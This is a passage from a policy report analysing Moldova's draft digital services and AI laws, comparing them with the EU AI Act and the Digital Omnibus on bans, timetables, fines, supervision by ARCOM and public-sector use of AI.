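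Journalists and rights groups have good reason to worry about other parts of the draft, above all the interim measures. ARCOM could block a website or app on preliminary evidence of a violation, without a judge's prior approval. The grounds include a risk of serious harm to "public order", which the draft does not define, and ARCOM could renew the block for as long as it considered necessary. Under the draft's ordinary procedure, only a court can restrict access, and only if ARCOM has already tried its other powers and the violation involves a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. An official who wanted to block a site quickly would therefore have an obvious reason to call the case urgent.

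The DSA also allows interim measures, but its article on them does not mention blocking, public order or elections. Its crisis procedure is also stricter, because the Commission can use it only on the recommendation of a board of national coordinators, while ARCOM could decide alone. Requiring a judge to confirm any block within a day or two would be a sensible fix.

The draft bars ARCOM from taking instructions from other authorities and forbids imposing a general duty on companies to monitor their users. Removal orders must identify the content and the legal basis, the company must tell the author about them, and they can be challenged in court. These safeguards are useful, but a news site taken offline during an election campaign might not win its case until after the vote.

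Another concern is the role of the Security and Intelligence Service, which the 2025 draft makes the competent authority for national security. This would let it send removal orders to platforms. *Proiect* (Ursachi, 2026) reports that a separate proposal from July 2026 would let the service order the blocking or removal of terrorist material online. The power is not unusual, since the EU has its own rules for removing terrorist content quickly. But an intelligence service works largely in secret, so it is harder for outsiders to see whether it uses the power fairly.

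Enforcement is also likely to be uneven. The authorities can get results from companies that respond to them, and the government plans voluntary agreements with Meta, TikTok, Google and other large platforms. It may be hardest to get Telegram to cooperate. In a survey published in 2023, 28% of people who went online at least once a week used it daily. If Facebook removes a network of fake accounts, the people behind it can continue on Telegram.

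## The draft AI law and its phased start

The digitalisation ministry is taking comments on its draft AI law until 8 December 2026. The law would enter into force on 1 January 2028 and apply in stages until 2031.

### How the bill stopped and came back

In October 2024, the ministry set out its first ideas in a non-binding White Paper on AI and data governance. The White Paper recommends adapting the country's rules quickly because of EU accession, and regulating the ethical use of AI, personal data and transparency in AI-based decisions. It also recommends changing the law so that data can be sent abroad to AI services such as OpenAI's.

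In September 2024, Moldova had also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which commits states to ensuring that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention binds a country only after it ratifies. Ciobanu's *#EUexplained. Artificial Intelligence*, an overview from June 2026, lists the signature but no ratification, and there was no sign of one by early December. The convention mostly sets principles, so Moldova would need a detailed national law in any case.

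In late 2025 the Government of Moldova planned to transpose the AI Act by the end of 2026. The European Commission then advised it to wait, because the EU was about to simplify the act. Rudenco reports in *European Commission has put the brakes on the AI Law in Moldova* that Iliev, the ministry's state secretary, said there was "no point in making a double effort". Sometime between January and the end of May 2026, the ministry also suspended a draft law on data management, which Iliev considered a precondition for regulating AI.

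The EU's amendments took effect on 27 July, and the ministry published its new draft four months later. Parliament is now very unlikely to meet the government's target of adopting the law by the end of 2026. A delay of a few months would matter little to the public, since the rules would not start before 2028, but it does affect the aim of closing Chapter 10.

### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

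The AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment) and manipulating people with techniques they cannot perceive. The next category is high-risk systems, which companies may sell under strict conditions. They include tools that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university, and AI that keeps products such as medical devices safe. The seller must manage the risks, document how the system works and design it so that a person can oversee it.

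Lighter rules require transparency. For example, a chatbot's users must know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must normally label it. The act sets almost no requirements for most other systems, such as spam filters.

The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind services such as ChatGPT. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks.

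The Digital Omnibus is the Commission's package of amendments to EU digital law. The part on AI became law first, as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and mainly delays existing rules. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment will start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in products will start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027. The EU explained that the technical standards were late and that many member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

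The amendments also ban AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They narrow the definition of a safety component to exclude systems that only make a product more convenient or efficient. Companies must take measures to help their staff understand AI, but no longer have to ensure that they do. The amendments also give the Commission's AI Office more power over AI systems that the developers of general-purpose models build themselves, and over AI inside the largest platforms.

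The Omnibus kept the AI Act's risk categories and most of its duties. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), concluded that companies have more time but not materially less work. Moldova therefore waited mostly for a new timetable. The rest of the Omnibus, still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, would amend the GDPR. If it passes, Moldova will have to revise a data protection law that has only just taken effect.

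### What the draft contains

The draft partially transposes the AI Act as amended in July, according to Moldpres' *MDED propune cadrul legal privind utilizarea inteligenței artificiale*. From 1 January 2028, it would ban subliminal manipulation, social scoring, abusive biometric surveillance and intimate deepfakes. Tribuna's *Proiectul de lege privind inteligența artificială* (2026) also lists emotion recognition at work and at school among the bans. All of these are also on the EU's list of banned practices.

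From 2029, companies and authorities would have transparency duties, including labelling deepfakes. People could also demand an explanation of important decisions made with the help of AI. Someone refused a bank loan based on an AI system's recommendation could ask what part the system had played and file a complaint.

The draft has special rules for public authorities, which must tell people when they use AI in a decision about them. Moldpres reports that a human must take any decision with legal effects and accept responsibility for it. Tribuna describes a narrower rule, under which authorities may not take unfavourable decisions by automation alone. Under Tribuna's version, a computer could approve a child benefit claim by itself but could not refuse one.

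Either version would go further than Law 195, which already restricts fully automated decisions but lets other legislation authorise them. It would still be hard to tell whether an official had considered a case or just clicked "accept", but making that official personally answerable gives them a reason to consider it.

Moldova would have to open a regulatory sandbox by 1 January 2029, where companies could test new products under supervision. The AI Act also requires member states to offer sandboxes. Moldova would recognise the documents and reports of Moldovan companies that had been through an EU sandbox. Before accession, EU authorities would not have to recognise those from a Moldovan sandbox, so a company that mainly wants to export may prefer to test in the EU.

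ARCOM would coordinate supervision and act as the single point of contact. Romania's planned AI law would similarly have the telecoms regulator ANCOM supervise the market and impose penalties, according to Money.ro's *România pregătește Legea pentru Inteligența Artificială* (2026). ARCOM knows how to inspect companies and handle technical files, but it has no experience judging whether a recruitment tool discriminates. It is also due to take on digital services.

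Iliev said on 26 November that the first stage would be to set up the authority and create a register of AI products developed in Moldova, including those for export, according to Moldpres' *Republica Moldova pregătește o lege pentru protejarea cetățenilor de deepfake-uri*. The EU's database mainly covers high-risk systems. If Moldova's register covers every locally made AI product, it will be broader than any register under the AI Act, and small software companies will have an extra form to fill in.

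### The two timetables

| Rules | Start in the EU | Start under the Moldovan draft |
|---|---|---|
| Most bans, including social scoring and manipulation | 2 February 2025 | 1 January 2028 |
| Ban on AI-made intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 | 1 January 2028 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | None reported |
| Chatbot disclosure and deepfake labels | 2 August 2026 | 2029 |
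| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit | 2 December 2027 | In stages, by 2031 |
| High-risk AI in products | 2 August 2028 | In stages, by 2031 |

The EU gave developers of systems on the market before August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply with EU rules.

The last stage of the Moldovan law, due in 2031, may never take effect. If Moldova joins the EU in 2030, as planned, the AI Act will replace the law before then, unless the accession treaty allows a transition period. A company that plans to comply by 2031 could therefore be a year late.

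News reports on the draft do not mention general-purpose models. If the ministry has left them out, Moldovans probably lose little, because the main developers are abroad and already have to follow the AI Act to sell in the EU. Only the Commission supervises these models inside the EU, so ARCOM would have to give up any such role on accession. Until then, it would probably have little power over foreign developers, as is the case with foreign platforms.

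It is less clear how the draft treats high-risk systems. The ministry has announced that companies' duties will take effect gradually, but the press coverage does not give the year each duty starts. That timetable is probably the most important detail in the law for companies.

### Fines

The maximum fine would be 2 million lei or 1% of worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice, and 1.5 million lei or 0.75% of turnover for other breaches (Popa, 2026, *Companiile care manipulează cu inteligența artificială riscă amenzi*).

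| Breach | Moldovan draft | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | 2 million lei (about €100,000) or 1% | €35 million or 7% |
| Most other breaches | 1.5 million lei (about €75,000) or 0.75% | €15 million or 3% |

Maximum fines for large companies are much lower in Moldova than in the EU. A company with a worldwide turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €7 billion in the EU for a prohibited practice, and up to €1 billion in Moldova. That is still far more than ARCOM could fine the same company under the 2025 digital services draft, which bases fines only on turnover from Moldova.

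Very small companies may face higher maximum fines in Moldova than in the EU. The AI Act caps fines for large companies at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the lower amount applies. A firm with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most 7%, or €70,000, in the EU for a prohibited practice. It is unclear which amount would apply in Moldova. If the ministry follows the data protection law and uses the higher one, the same firm could owe about €100,000. If it copies the EU's rule for small firms, the maximum falls to €10,000. The second option better fits the law's aim of giving small companies time to grow.

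Few companies are likely to pay such sums at first. Popa reports that for the first three years the authorities will emphasise warnings and give companies deadlines to fix problems. If that period starts with the law on 1 January 2028, it will end just as Moldova hopes to join the EU. ARCOM might then have to apply the EU's much higher fines with almost no experience of imposing fines.

### A recruitment tool sold in Moldova and Romania

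Suppose a software firm in Chișinău sells employers in Moldova and Romania a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The AI Act covers companies outside the EU that place AI systems on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley (2026) notes, so the software firm has to follow two sets of rules.

The EU's bans on certain AI practices already apply in Romania. A recruitment tool used there cannot guess candidates' emotions from their video interviews, because the Commission interprets the ban on emotion recognition at work as covering recruitment. If the tool includes a chatbot, candidates must know that they are interacting with one.

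The AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the heavier duties start on 2 December 2027. The firm will have to check its training data for bias, keep technical documentation, enable employers to overrule the ranking, assess its own compliance and appoint a representative in the EU. A version on sale before that date is exempt until the firm significantly changes its design. Software changes often, so the exemption may not last long.

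The firm has no AI-specific duties in Moldova today, although Law 195 already limits fully automated rejections. Under the draft law, the emotion feature would become illegal on 1 January 2028. Transparency duties and candidates' right to an explanation would follow in 2029, and the high-risk duties at some point up to 2031.

Moldova's later dates save this firm very little. It has to do the work for its Romanian customers by the end of 2027, and maintaining a second, less careful version for Moldova would probably cost more than selling one version in both countries. The delay mainly helps firms that sell only in Moldova.

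From December 2027, Romanian employers that use AI to rank job applicants will have duties of their own, such as assigning someone competent to oversee the tool and telling candidates that they are using it. A Moldovan employer could buy the same software in 2028 and ignore its safeguards. A rejected candidate in Chișinău could complain to the data protection centre, but might not know that software had ranked them.

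### The AI programme and AI in public services

The ministry is consulting on a national AI programme alongside the law. The Government of Moldova's *Conceptul Programului Național privind Inteligența Artificială și Guvernanța Datelor* planned the programme for 2026–2030, but the version now open for comment covers 2027–2030, according to Jurnal TV's *Republica Moldova urmează să adopte cadrul legal* (2026).

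The concept has five objectives: a legal framework, AI education and retraining, better computing and data infrastructure, research and business adoption, and AI in public administration. According to the concept, Moldova lacks specialists, computing power and good government data, and few small businesses outside the IT sector use AI.

The programme has an initial budget of about 46.8 million lei (€2.3 million) to digitalise public services, improve AI skills and encourage innovation. The ministry wants Moldova to produce technology rather than only consume it. The budget can pay for training courses and some pilot projects, but serious computing infrastructure would cost far more.

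A separate bill would officially allow public institutions to use AI when they provide services, within limits set by law. The ministry drafted it with the Electronic Governance Agency, according to Rudenco's *Government agencies will be authorized to use AI in service delivery*. Eugen Osmochescu, then the digitalisation minister, said in April 2026 that the government also plans to use EVO, its public services portal, for AI and content generation (Radio Moldova's *AI and data protection*).

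If Parliament passes the public services bill before the general AI law, authorities could be using AI on people's applications well before that law's safeguards start in 2028. The bill would then need its own rules on human decisions, notification and complaints.

### Whether the phasing makes sense

Iliev argues that the law gives companies European standards and "time to grow, to test and to adapt". Alexandru Gozun, president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Moldova, had made a similar request in April. He supported alignment with the EU but wanted companies to keep enough room to innovate and build their own AI products, according to Radio Moldova. Most responses to the November draft are still to come.

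Moldova has good reasons to delay the high-risk rules, which depend on technical standards that the EU has not finished and on specialists whom Moldova does not have. ARCOM needs time to hire people who can assess an AI system. The EU postponed its own rules for similar reasons, even though it has far more money and staff. If Moldova had passed its law in early 2026, the dates would have been wrong and it would have had to amend the law within months.

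These are much weaker reasons to delay the bans. A company does not need a technical standard to stop scoring people on their social behaviour, and the EU gave companies only six months to comply with its first bans. Iliev herself described AI in Moldova as "a jungle" and cited identity theft and deepfakes as reasons to regulate. Under her ministry's draft, making an intimate deepfake of someone would not breach the AI law until 2028, although the victim may be able to use other laws.

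The start date for labelling deepfakes is also awkward, because it falls a few months after Moldova's next presidential election, due in late 2028. The duty would bind parties, campaign agencies and media companies inside the country, but it would not stop a foreign network that ignores Moldovan law.

The ministry could keep the long timetable for high-risk systems and start the bans a few months after adoption. The duties on public authorities could start at the same time as the bans, since telling someone that AI played a part in a decision requires little more than an extra sentence in a letter.
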